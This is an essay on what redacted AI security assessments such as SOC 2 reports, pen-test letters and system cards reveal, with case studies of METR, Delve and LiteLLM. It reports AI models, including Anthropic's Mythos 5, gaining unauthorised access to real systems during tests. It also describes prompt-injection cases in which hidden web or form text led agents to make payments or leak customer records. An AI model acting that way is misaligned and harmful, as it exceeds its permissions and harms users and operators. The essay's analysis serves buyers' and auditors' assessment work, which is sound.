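# What outsiders can learn from redacted summaries of paid AI security assessments

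## What the four kinds of document are and who may read them

Companies that build or sell AI systems pay for several kinds of security and safety assessment. Accountants examine how a company guards its customers' data, hired testers try to break into its software, independent researchers report flaws for a reward, and AI developers test how their models behave before release. Outsiders rarely see the full results. They usually see only a summary, which here means any version of an assessment that goes to people who did not commission it. A summary may be a one-page letter, a short public report, a count of flaws, or a long document with passages missing. The assessor is the outside person or firm that carries out the assessment, whether an auditor, a tester or an evaluator.

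A buyer at a retail company might want an AI agent to handle customer service. An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, as well as writing text. The vendor sends the buyer a SOC 2 report, a one-page penetration-test letter, a link to a bug bounty page and the system card of the model inside the agent. The buyer wants to know whether it is safe to connect the agent to customer data, but none of these four documents was written to answer that question. The question is about deployment risk, the chance and size of harm from the system as the retailer will use it, with its tools, data and permissions.

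The bundle is realistic, though it may contain more than a buyer would usually get. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers the public documentation of 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Only four had a system card for the agent itself. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 and no information on third-party testing for 23. Security paperwork was much easier to find. Eighteen agents had a bug bounty or a similar reporting programme, and all but five had a documented compliance standard. The researchers read only public material and did no testing of their own, so some of the missing safety work may exist in private. HubSpot's agent builder Breeze, one of the agents they reviewed, is close to the buyer's situation. HubSpot lists SOC 2 among its credentials and names Packetlabs as its penetration tester, but publishes neither the method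 nor the results.

The table sets out who stands behind each document. Scope means the systems, versions, dates and kinds of failure that an assessment covers.

| Document | Who commissions and pays | Who sets the scope | Who writes it | Who may read it | Question behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | The vendor | The vendor's management | Management describes the system; an accountant gives the opinion | Customers, likely customers, partners and regulators with enough knowledge of the system | Did the vendor's safeguards meet the chosen criteria? |
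| Penetration-test letter | The vendor | The vendor, in agreement with the testing firm | The testing firm | Anyone to whom the vendor sends it | Did an outside firm attack the named systems, and how did that broadly go? |
| Bug bounty page | The company that offers the rewards | The same company | The same company | Anyone | Which flaws will the company pay outsiders to report? |
| System card | The model's developer | The developer | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | Anyone | How did the model do in the developer's chosen tests? |

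### The SOC 2 report and its public version

Accountants write System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports under the rules of their American institute, the AICPA. According to AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*, the reports are meant to help customers assess the risks of outsourcing a service. They cover controls, which are rules, processes or technical measures meant to prevent or detect a security failure, such as a rule that managers review every quarter who has access to customer records.

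A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published one on its security controls "as of August 1, 2025", titled *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025). For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually six to twelve months according to Wolters Kluwer (2022), a publisher for the accounting trade. In the quarterly review example, a Type 1 opinion means that the rule would work if people followed it, and for a Type 2 opinion the accountant also looks for evidence that they did.

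*Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists three parts of a full Type 2 report. It is an appendix to a witness's written statement on the cybersecurity of health benefit plans, hosted on the US Department of Labor's website. The three parts are management's description of its system, management's written assertion that the description is fair and the controls were well designed and effective, and the accountant's opinion on both, with a list of the tests and their results. The accountant judges the vendor partly against service commitments that the vendor drafted itself. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance" that the vendor kept them, based on AICPA criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

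According to the audit firm KPMG's *SOC2* (2025), management also decides before the accountant starts which services and which of the five subjects to include, whether to have a Type 1 or a Type 2, which months to cover and how to treat suppliers. It may leave a supplier's controls out of the examination, which accountants call a carve-out. An AI vendor's suppliers could include both the cloud host and the company whose model runs the agent, so carve-outs could leave a lot unexamined.

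Under AICPA's rules, the buyer can see the report as a prospective customer who understands the system, but the general public can't. OpenAI's latest report covers July 2025 to June 2026, and only authenticated users can open it on the company's *Trust Portal*. Anthropic holds both types of report and asks customers to request copies.

A SOC 3 report covers the same subjects as a SOC 2 report in less detail, and companies can give it to anyone, as AICPA's *SOC 2® Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2023) explains. AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 3® Report* (2023) contains management's assertion, the boundaries of the system, the main commitments and the accountant's report, but omits the detailed list of controls and test results. Readers therefore learn that an accountant reached an opinion but cannot retrace how. For instance, Salesforce's *SOC 3 Report* (2026)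 covers the security, availability and confidentiality of the platform behind its Agentforce agents from September 2025 to January 2026.

### The letter, the bounty and the card

In a penetration test, a firm attacks a client's systems with permission. Packetlabs, the firm HubSpot named, describes the letter of attestation, a short version of the test report for outsiders, in *What is a Penetration Testing Letter of Attestation?*. The letter typically names the client and the tester and gives the dates, method, general scope and broad outcome, such as "No critical findings identified". The full report adds screenshots, steps to reproduce each attack, risk ratings and advice on repairs.

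Packetlabs' list of typical contents omits two things that matter to the buyer. The first is how much effort went into the test. The dates put a rough ceiling on it, but the reader does not learn how many people worked on the test or how much of the product they reached. A count of findings has to be judged against this denominator, meaning the number of attempts, hours or tests. The second is anything specific to AI. Packetlabs' examples of scope are networks, web applications, cloud environments, programming interfaces and mobile apps. A customer-service agent might fall under "web application", but the buyer still couldn't tell whether anyone had tried to make it misbehave through prompts.

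In a bug bounty, a company offers money to any outsider who finds and reports a flaw of a specified kind, so it pays for results instead of time. OpenAI pays larger cash rewards for flaws with greater severity and impact, and promises safe harbour, an assurance that it will not take action against people who test in good faith. The bounty page is an offer that no assessor signs, and it doesn't show how many people have taken it up.

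The system card comes from the model's developer, which is often a different company from the agent's vendor. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sorts the usual contents of a system card into four groups: intended use, the model and its training data, test results, and known limitations. It also notes that developers share no common format. Meta has published 22 cards for systems such as Facebook's and Instagram's feeds, while Google and Microsoft put similar material into documents with other names.

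The card is usually the longest of the four documents, and the one in which the examined company has the most say. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes safety tests carried out in line with the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy. It is a self-assessment, because the developer wrote the policy, chose the tests and reported the results. The results can still be correct, and a developer knows its model better than anyone.

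### Three things that can fail

An assessment can cover the company's information security, the product built on a model, or the model's own behaviour. Readers tend to confuse these three, but any one can fail while the other two are sound.

SOC 2 reports and conventional penetration tests deal mainly with failures of a vendor's information security in which the AI plays no part. For example, a thief might use a vendor employee's stolen password to log in to the vendor's support console and copy a year of customer conversations.

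An AI product can fail even when every password is safe. An agent reads text from many places, and the model may treat some of that text as instructions, a weakness called prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes a case closer to customer service, in which text that a stranger submitted through a public web form could mislead the Agentforce agent into leaking customer records. Researchers at the firm Zenity told Salesforce in June 2026, and Salesforce completed the fix on August 18. The accountant behind the Agentforce SOC 3 may have made no mistake, since the period it covered ended in January and giving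 an opinion on controls does not involve trying to fool the agent.

The model also matters. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests before release. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to the exercises they were given. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to attack anything. That seems fair for a refund agent, but Anthropic is judging its own product, and its follow-up work is less reassuring. When its researchers altered the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in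 a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

A good result for one object is only weak evidence about the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion reached by treating one part as the whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still enable harm once a company connects it to a series of tools. A new tool or a looser filter can change the risk even if the model stays the same. The paper is about the leading developers, but the retailer, as a buyer further down the supply chain, has the same problem. The developer tested the model without the retailer's data, the vendor can't foresee every use, and the retailer can't inspect the model.

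### Why outsiders get summaries

The most obvious reason to restrict full reports is that attackers could use them. A full penetration-test report may contain network layouts, login logic and working methods of attack, and Packetlabs warns clients against passing it around. For the same reason, AI developers withhold details of how someone might misuse their models to make weapons. The case for secrecy is strongest before a flaw is fixed. Zenity published its Agentforce findings in September, after the fix, which suggests that some secrecy can be temporary. Publishing after a fix still carries risk, since Zenity's researchers noted that other companies' agents can combine the same ingredients.

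The client owns the report, having paid for it, and generally decides who sees it. It may have trade secrets to protect from competitors, but it can also use this control to withhold an embarrassing result. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is withholding material to protect legitimate secrets or to avoid embarrassment.

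Assessors have their own reasons to limit who reads their reports. SOC 2 opinions include a standard paragraph that names the permitted readers and adds that the report "should not be used by anyone other than these specified parties", as worded in *Why You Can’t Freely Share Your SOC 2 Report* by Sensiba, another audit firm. With fewer permitted readers, fewer people can later claim that they relied on the opinion and lost money. The restriction also guards against misreading, because some controls work only if the customer does its part, and someone unfamiliar with the system may not know that.

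Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. They propose summarised or redacted versions for outsiders and full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators. Redaction means removing text from a document before sharing it, whether or not a mark shows the gap. If there is a black bar, the reader can at least see that something was removed. Letters and SOC 3 reports are written as short documents and have no bars.

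### What a document is worth as evidence

A document that addresses a different question can still shift the buyer's opinion. The size of the shift should depend on the document's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the document if the system is sound divided by the probability of seeing it if the system is not.

Someone looking for a quiet flat asks the landlord about the neighbours, and the landlord says they are no trouble. Nearly all landlords say this, whether their tenants are quiet or noisy, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the answer is almost no evidence of quiet, even when it is true. The flat-hunter then comes back at midnight on a Saturday, stands in the stairwell and hears silence. Silence is common in a quiet building and much rarer in a noisy one, so the ratio is well above one and the visit should count as evidence. It isn't conclusive, because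 noisy neighbours sometimes go away for the weekend.

A calibrated judgment is an estimate whose stated confidence matches how often such estimates prove right. If the flat-hunter judges many flats to be quiet, each with seventy per cent confidence, about seven in ten should be quiet. Taking every landlord's word is poor calibration, and so is ignoring the midnight visit. Brundage and colleagues set "well-calibrated trust" as the aim for AI systems, which can mean less trust as well as more.

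For each document in the bundle, the buyer can ask how easily a vendor whose agent leaks data could have obtained the same one. Almost any company can put up a bug bounty page. A company that ignores its own rules would find it harder to get a Type 2 report with a year of test results, but a company can follow all of its rules and still sell an agent that treats whatever it reads in a web form as true.

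## METR's SOC 2 report: what a full report shows

Most companies show their SOC 2 reports only to customers and other approved readers, but METR has put its whole Type 1 report online. METR, which has about 30 staff, studies whether AI models could cause catastrophes by acting on their own. AI developers sometimes give it access to models that they have not released or even announced, so they have good reason to ask how well it keeps secrets. The 40-page report covers the Production Inspect Action Platform, the computer system on which METR runs its tests. A SOC 2 report on the retailer's vendor would have the same basic parts.

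### Who vouches for what

The report begins with the opinion of the auditor, Insight Assurance, an accounting firm in Tampa, Florida. The firm concludes that, as of August 1, 2025, METR's description properly presented the platform it had "designed and implemented" and the controls were suitably designed. This means the controls would give reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, that METR would meet its security commitments "if its controls operated effectively". The firm therefore accepts that the platform existed, but takes no position on whether anyone at METR followed the rules.

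Insight Assurance signed the report on December 16, 2025, four and a half months after the date its opinion covers, and warned that controls can become inadequate as conditions change. METR reports one later change, the move of its main internal service from an older system, Vivaria, to Inspect Action. That probably makes the report more useful, since METR now does more of its work on the platform the auditor examined. But a reader can't tell how much the platform changed during the move.

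The opinion ends with the usual restriction to certain groups of readers, including business partners. A developer that lends METR a model would probably qualify as a business partner. Journalists can open the same file, but Insight Assurance did not write the opinion for them.

In management's one-page assertion, METR makes the same two statements in its own name, "to the best of our knowledge and belief". The assertion reflects how the parties divide the work. METR identified the risks, chose the criteria, stated the controls and wrote the description, and the auditor judged the result.

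METR chose only Security from AICPA's five categories, so the opinion does not cover whether the platform stays available or produces correct test results. It also does not cover Confidentiality, which a developer with a secret model might look for first, although some Security controls, such as encryption and limits on access, also protect secrets.

In the system description, METR sets out its security commitments and the boundaries of the platform. The scope includes the servers that run the tests, the stored results, the proxy service through which METR reaches the models, and the tools for releasing new code. It excludes non-production accounts and "developer sandboxes", where engineers try out code. These sandboxes are different from the sealed environments in which METR runs the models, which are in scope. The exclusion is reasonable if no developer's secrets ever reach the excluded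 areas, but the report contains no statement on that.

The list of controls fills the last 18 pages. AICPA's Security category has 33 criteria, each a general aim, such as removing people's access when they no longer need it. METR lists the controls meant to achieve each aim under nearly all of them. The list has about 144 numbered entries but only about 65 different controls, because many serve several criteria. For example, vulnerability scanning, an automated search for known flaws, appears under eight. This repetition is legitimate, but it makes the number of controls look larger than it is.

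Most entries in the list begin with "The company" and could describe almost any software firm. The list's introduction refers to "the period August 1, 2025", apparently a leftover from a Type 2 template. Stock wording doesn't prove that the work was careless. However, *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that AICPA wants its peer reviewers to look for risks to quality as firms take on more SOC 2 engagements.

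### What Amazon has to get right

METR rents its servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the report does not cover Amazon's controls. Insight Assurance makes its opinion conditional on Amazon carrying out the controls that METR relies on. METR lists only two of these, guarding the data centres and destroying old hardware. For one of the 33 criteria, on physical access, METR lists no control of its own and relies entirely on Amazon.

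The description suggests that METR depends on its suppliers for more than that. METR credits its platform provider with "an effective firewall around all METR application containers", and writes that "AWS is responsible for designing and configuring the METR processing system architecture". The line about AWS may be loose drafting, because cloud customers normally configure their own systems. If METR meant it literally, the list of what it needs from Amazon is too short. If not, the description contains a small mistake even though the auditor reviewed it.

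None of this suggests that Amazon's security is poor. Amazon has its own SOC 2 report, which METR commits to reviewing every year. A developer that wants assurance about the whole system would need to read Amazon's report as well.

### Three promises

The table follows three of METR's promises from the description to the list of controls. The last column gives the check an auditor could make for a Type 2 report.

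| Subject | Promise in the description | Entry in the list of controls | Possible Type 2 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing access when someone leaves | Within three days, on all systems in scope | Checklists ensure that access ends "within SLAs" | Compare departure dates with the dates when accounts closed |
| Patching | Critical security patches within three days, others within seven | Patching as part of routine maintenance and after the discovery of flaws | Compare the dates of discovery and repair |
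| Penetration tests | Tests of the production environment | No entry names them | None, unless METR adds a control |

SLAs are service-level agreements, which here means agreed deadlines. The list doesn't say how long they are, though three days is the natural reading, and the patching entry has no deadline at all. That could matter in a later Type 2 examination, because an auditor who tests the controls as listed would find "routine maintenance" much easier to confirm than repair within three days.

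The AICPA publishes points of focus, which are notes on what a company might consider under each criterion. Judging by Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the 2022 version is stricter than METR's list on two of these subjects. It covers immediately restricting access for remote employees who lose their jobs, where METR's list allows three days, and promptly identifying, testing, approving and verifying patches. However, a company's controls need not address every point of focus, as the audit firm Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls meet the criterion itself.

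METR may well carry out penetration tests. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) mentions at least annual security testing and audits, but does not name a testing firm or give a date or a result.

The SOC 2 report contains no evidence that METR kept any of the three promises. Insight Assurance describes its work only in general terms, such as "obtaining an understanding of the system", and does not mention any departing employee's file. METR published the full report and hid nothing, but Type 1 reports do not include test results.

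### What a Type 2 report would add

A few companies have published full Type 2 reports that can be compared with METR's. QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2026) covers the year to February 28, 2026. It has the same four sections as METR's, but the title of the last one adds "tests of controls". Automation Consultants' *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) covers six months and has a section of "Testing Matrices".

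In such a section, the auditor describes how it tested each control and what it found. For frequent events, such as software changes, the auditor usually checks a sample. A case where the control did not work is called an exception. The auditor can still give a clean opinion if it considers the exceptions minor, so a careful reader reads the test results as well as the opinion.

A small organisation may have too few cases for even a perfect result to be strong evidence that its controls work. Suppose three people leave METR in a year and the auditor finds that all three lost their access on time. If METR tended to miss its deadline in one case out of five, three departures would still produce a perfect record about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). With thirty departures, the chance of a perfect record would fall to about one in 800.

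AI companies with Type 2 reports tend to publish less than METR does. Goodfire, which builds tools for studying the inside of AI models, reported in *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* that its auditor had found no exceptions. Anyone can download the SOC 3 version from Goodfire's trust page, but readers have to request the full report. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict theirs in similar ways. Unlike METR's report, which includes the controls but no tests, Goodfire's announcement gives the outcome of the tests but not the controls, the period or the number of cases. It also doesn't name the product that the auditor examined, although it invites readers to ask about access to its Silico platform.

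### What a developer lending METR a model would learn

METR's report addresses a developer's main worry, the confidentiality of its unreleased models. METR promises to protect "collaborator data", which includes the performance, identity and even existence of these models, at least as well as its own company data. It mentions code names, separation of information within teams, short retention and client-side encryption, which keeps files unreadable except on approved devices. But METR calls these "examples of methods that have been used" and doesn't commit to using any of them for a particular model. None of the four appears in the list of controls, so an auditor who later tested that list would have no reason to test those methods.

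METR's own account has much more of what the developer wants to know. Each unreleased model gets an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers who work on its evaluation can generate or see its output. New staff practise answering awkward questions about secret work. METR also warns staff that the names of calendar events may appear on the displays outside meeting rooms. These details suggest that somebody has thought about how leaks happen, and I expect them to matter more to a developer than another line about firewalls.

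However, the developer has an auditor's opinion only on the general document, not on that more specific account. METR also calls its Type 1 report a "certification", which is a strong word for an opinion on the design of controls on one day.

The developer would not learn whether METR had any leaks before August 2025. In the SOC 2 report, METR states only that no significant incidents have affected its services since the examination date. The developer would also learn little about containment. METR describes its test environments as secure and sandboxed, but no listed control mentions an AI model or what would stop one from reaching the internet. This matters in practice because Anthropic's incidents of July 2026 began with a test environment that was online by mistake. The report still helps the developer ask for the right evidence, such as the dates when METR closed the accounts of the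 last few people to leave and the letter from the latest penetration test.

### What the criteria reach in an AI product

The retailer has a harder problem, because it needs to know about the agent as well as the company behind it. If its vendor had a report like METR's, the criteria would cover some of the retailer's worries well. The vendor would have to show how it limits which employees can read customers' conversations, how it monitors its systems for unusual activity, and how it approves changes before they go live. A new model or rewritten instructions for the agent would presumably count as a change. But the criterion on changes requires testing and doesn't specify which tests, so a vendor could check that the new version still issues refunds correctly without ever trying to trick it.

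Misleading inputs are harder. One criterion calls for protection against "threats from sources outside its system boundaries", and a hidden instruction in a web form fits that description. METR lists seven controls under this criterion, including firewalls, encrypted connections, intrusion detection and patching. An agent vendor could list the same seven, and a hidden instruction in a customer's message could still get past all of them, because the agent has to read customers' messages to do its job. The Agentforce flaw worked through this kind of open channel.

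The criteria also call for "least privilege", which means giving each user no more access than the job requires. A good vendor would apply this to the agent's own account, but METR's controls here are about people. They consist of quarterly access reviews, job roles and checklists for leavers. With a customer-service agent, the retailer, rather than the vendor, may decide which records and tools to connect. SOC 2 reports have a section for controls that customers must operate themselves. METR needs none from its users, but this section is one of the first to check in an agent vendor's report, because the vendor may have left it to the retailer to limit the agent's permissions.

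The model's behaviour fits best under Processing Integrity, another category that METR left out. According to Baker Tilly, an examination in this category may cover controls over a model's inputs, processing and outputs. For example, a company might test a model for accuracy and bias before deployment and then monitor it for errors. Such an examination would tell the retailer much more than a Security report. Still, the auditor judges the controls against the vendor's own commitments, and a vendor that promises accurate refunds has not necessarily promised that its agent will resist manipulation.

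### AICPA's plans for AI

AICPA is trying to close some of these gaps. According to the security consultancy Tevora (2026), AICPA's published criteria in August 2026 were still the 2017 set with the 2022 points of focus. Insight Assurance used the same set for METR. In October AICPA released new draft criteria for comment, with points of focus on prompt manipulation, data poisoning (planting harmful material in training data), model monitoring, AI governance and automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Comments are open until January 15, 2027. If AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027, though companies may adopt it earlier.

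The AI material would come as points of focus, so if AICPA keeps its present approach, a vendor could still get a clean opinion without a specific control against prompt manipulation. The change could still help, because an auditor with the subject on its list is more likely to ask about it, but the auditor may not be able to judge the answer. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* lists the audit team's competence among the issues that AI raises for these examinations. Judging an agent's defences against hidden instructions takes much more specialist knowledge than comparing two dates in a leaver's file.

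*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that in November AICPA also proposed new criteria for the system description. That could matter as much to the retailer, since a vendor would have to explain in the description what its agent does and which suppliers it depends on.

In October, without waiting for the new criteria, AICPA launched an AI certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with a separate standard, AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). If an ordinary SOC 2 report already covered those risks, there would be little reason to add a second standard. A retailer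 whose vendor sends only the SOC 2 report can ask whether the vendor has applied for the combined certification, and which agent it would cover.

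## Delve and LiteLLM: when hundreds of reports say the same thing

The leftover template phrase in METR's report is a small flaw. In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous group of customers, made a far more serious accusation about template text against Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies get through security audits. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the company was producing SOC 2 reports with the auditor's conclusions filled in before any auditor had examined the client. The company denies it.

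The dispute matters to the retailer because, if a careless vendor could get a Type 2 report by filling in a form, the report would be little evidence that a vendor is careful.

### What the leaked files contain

In December 2025 several hundred Delve clients received an anonymous email. The sender claimed that a Delve spreadsheet with links to clients' audit reports had been open to anyone on the internet, and that the reports were fraudulent. A few days later Delve's chief executive wrote to clients, accepting that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports but calling the claims of fraud false (DeepDelver reproduces the reply).

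Of the 575 files DeepDelver collected from the leak, 494 were SOC 2 reports and 81 were forms for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The group found the same clumsy sentence about security software on employees' devices in 493 of the 494 reports. The sentence is in the system description, which the client is supposed to write. Another sentence, which has a grammatical mistake, appears in 492.

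When the wording changed, it changed in all the reports at once. For example, a sentence about organisation charts was missing the word "The" until early August 2025, and all later reports include it. The passages on cloud hosting are the same except for the provider's name.

Clients could have produced much of this by accepting a standard description without editing it. That would be lazy, but it wouldn't show that the auditors did nothing. The test results are harder to explain this way. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports in the leak contain the same tests with the same results, and in every one the auditor supposedly could not test the same four controls.

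| Control | Reason given for not testing it | What the reason implies across 259 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to security incidents | No incidents during the period | No client reported a single incident |
| Telling staff about changes in key personnel | No significant changes | No client made a significant change in its key staff |
| Holding cybersecurity insurance | No cyber incidents | The reason doesn't fit, since an auditor can simply read the policy |
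| Deleting a customer's data when the customer leaves | No customers left | No client lost a customer |

"Could not test" is a legitimate result in a single report, since an auditor can't check how a company handled an incident if there was no incident. Its repetition across so many reports looks wrong. DeepDelver says most of these reports cover three months. Suppose a small company has an 80 per cent chance of going that long without a significant change in its key staff. A statement that there was no such change is then probably true in any one report. If the companies are independent of one another, the chance that it is true in all 259 is less than one in a trillion trillion (0.8²⁵⁹). Even if each company's chance were 99 per cent, the chance for all 259 would be only about 7 per cent.

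There were somewhat fewer clients than files, because the spreadsheet also held test entries and repeated attempts at the same report. In one test entry, someone had typed "g" into almost every field, and the resulting document still contained an independent auditor's report. Some drafts for real clients had no company description, diagram or signature yet, but already had the auditor's opinion, tests and results. Another draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and a different firm's licence number under the opinion.

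### What a reader of one report could see

A buyer who received one of these reports would have seen nothing odd about most of it. It had all the usual sections. The sentence about device security is badly written, but honest companies often write badly too. The copying is visible only when someone compares two reports, and few people outside the audit firm ever hold many of them because SOC 2 reports are restricted. Keeping each client's report confidential is reasonable, but it also hid the copying across clients.

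A very careful reader could still have caught a few things. The line about insurance makes no sense even in a single copy, and the result on security incidents is missing a word ("because there no security incidents"). The one report without the shared device-security sentence came from a subsidiary of a listed company, which had written its own detailed description. The company stated there that the examination covered all five of AICPA's categories, but the tests covered only Security, a mismatch a buyer could have noticed from that document alone. DeepDelver found that the tests were the same as in all the other reports.

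Most outsiders would have seen even less evidence. A Delve client could publish a trust page, which is a web page listing its security measures. DeepDelver's members say that their company's page was complete before they had done any work, and that it listed a penetration test and data recovery drills that never took place. A SOC 3 report would not have helped much, because it leaves out the tests in which the repetition was most revealing.

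### Delve's reply

On March 20, a few days after the post appeared, Delve published *Response to Misleading Claims*. Its main point is that Delve does not issue audit reports. Delve's software gathers evidence, and licensed audit firms test the controls and sign the final reports. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve expects overlap between reports because many companies adopt the same set of controls and the auditors supply the templates. It describes its ready-made board minutes and policies as starting points that customers must check and edit.

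Delve's reply is partly fair. Two companies that use the same software and face the same 33 criteria will list similar controls, and an auditor may well test them in the same way. But a template can't explain identical findings about what happened at different companies, and the reply doesn't address the four untestable controls.

In its reply, Delve says that customers receive a draft report to edit, and "next" the auditors independently test the controls. If the drafts already contained test results, as DeepDelver alleges, somebody wrote those results before the auditors tested the controls.

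DeepDelver compared the drafts with the final reports that clients had published and found no difference except the auditor's digital signature. The group gives two clients as examples and asserts that the same holds for the rest. This would count against a defence by Delve that the auditors corrected the drafts later. An auditor who had really tested everything and agreed with the draft could also have left it unchanged, but it is hard to believe that this happened hundreds of times with the same four exceptions to testing.

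In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, the chief executive apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, stopping "any automation that interacts with audit workflows" and offering customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. In an earlier notice, it had promised to let customers follow its conversations with their auditors. These measures suggest that Delve's software had been involved in the auditors' side of the work to some degree, though none of this is an admission that reports were false.

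The same statement describes the leak as a targeted cyberattack by someone who bought Delve's service under false pretences, and accuses the anonymous authors of mixing fabricated claims with material taken out of context. The authors are not neutral. They write as angry customers, and they admit that their own company sent inaccurate security answers to its customers and kept quiet about it. But stolen files can still be genuine, and the counts require less trust in the authors than the rest of the accusation does, because they published the files and anyone can search them. Matching sentences are not enough to establish their claims about who at Delve knew what, or about how individual audit firms work.

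### The attack on LiteLLM

Four days after Delve's first reply, its customer LiteLLM was in trouble for a different reason. LiteLLM makes an AI gateway, which lets developers reach more than 100 AI models through one interface. A vendor like the retailer's might well use it in its agent. TechInformed, a trade publication, found that LiteLLM's website advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO 27001 certification. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the earlier certification work, and DigitalToday, a Korean news site, adds that LiteLLM had hired Delve twice.

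The attack probably began with Trivy, a tool developers use to scan their software for security flaws. Trivy's maintainer, Aqua Security, says an attacker used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of the tool on March 19. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically whenever it built a new release.

LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* describes three weaknesses that worsened the incident. The company had not specified which version of Trivy to use, so its system could pick up a malicious one. All the steps of building a release shared one environment, where a malicious tool could reach secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets included long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM.

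On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, someone uploaded two unauthorised versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. PyPI blocked them about 40 minutes later. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched computers for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The attack was discovered partly by luck, because the malware had a bug that crashed computers. The research firm FutureSearch, which says it was the first to report the problem to PyPI, traced a crash to the malware.

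The possible victims were people who installed or updated LiteLLM that day without specifying an older version. Some may not have known they used it, because other programs, such as tools for building AI agents, can install it automatically. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the software up to 16:00 UTC to check their machines, and to treat every password on an affected machine as stolen. Customers of its hosted service and users of its official Docker image, a ready-made package, were safe. At the end of March, people were downloading LiteLLM about 3.5 million times a day, or nearly 100,000 times every 40 minutes on average. The number of victims is probably much smaller, since many downloads are automatic repeats or older versions.

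LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced its credentials and brought in the security firm Mandiant to investigate. On March 30, in *LiteLLM + Vanta*, it announced that it would redo both certifications with Delve's competitor Vanta and independent auditors. The post does not mention Delve. A later notice, *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, confirms that the new SOC 2 report is finished but does not name the auditor or mention ISO 27001.

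### Was the audit to blame?

Whether LiteLLM's original audit was sound is a separate question from whether a sound audit would have prevented the attack. The two stories broke within days of each other, so readers could easily conclude that hackers got in because a bad audit had passed a company with bad security.

There are reasons to doubt LiteLLM's audit, but no proof that it was bad. LiteLLM used Delve, and if DeepDelver is right about hundreds of other reports, LiteLLM's might have had the same problem. To find out, someone would need to look at what LiteLLM's auditor did. LiteLLM decided to start again with a different company, but it could have done so either because the audit was bad or because customers no longer trusted a good one.

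The published accounts don't show that a poor audit caused the attack, though a good one might have limited the damage. Long-lived passwords in a shared environment are a recognisable weakness, and an auditor who asked how LiteLLM restricted access to them might have prompted a change. But SOC 2 auditors test the controls that the company lists, and a company can list sensible controls on staff access without mentioning what a scanning tool can access.

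An auditor would probably have counted the scanner in LiteLLM's favour, because vulnerability scanning is a common control and auditors normally accept a tool like Trivy as evidence that a company is doing it. An audit of the previous few months also couldn't have revealed that the tool would become malicious on March 19.

A second attack on LiteLLM is a further reason not to expect too much from audits. By the end of March the company had rebuilt its release system with separate environments and stricter checks. On October 21 an attacker got into it anyway and published another version that steals credentials, as LiteLLM (2026) reported the same day. According to its early account, the attacker had to defeat several independent controls, though two days later the company warned that some of its first assumptions had been wrong. The notice about the new SOC 2 report is undated, so readers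 can't tell from it whether LiteLLM already had the report at the time, but even a valid report wouldn't have ruled out the attack.

### What AICPA and the courts have done

The AICPA was worried about quick SOC 2 audits before DeepDelver's post. Its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, had published an article on promises of "fast and easy" reports in February 2026. In May the AICPA told its peer reviewers what to look for. In peer review, accountants from outside a firm examine a selection of the firm's work, normally every three years.

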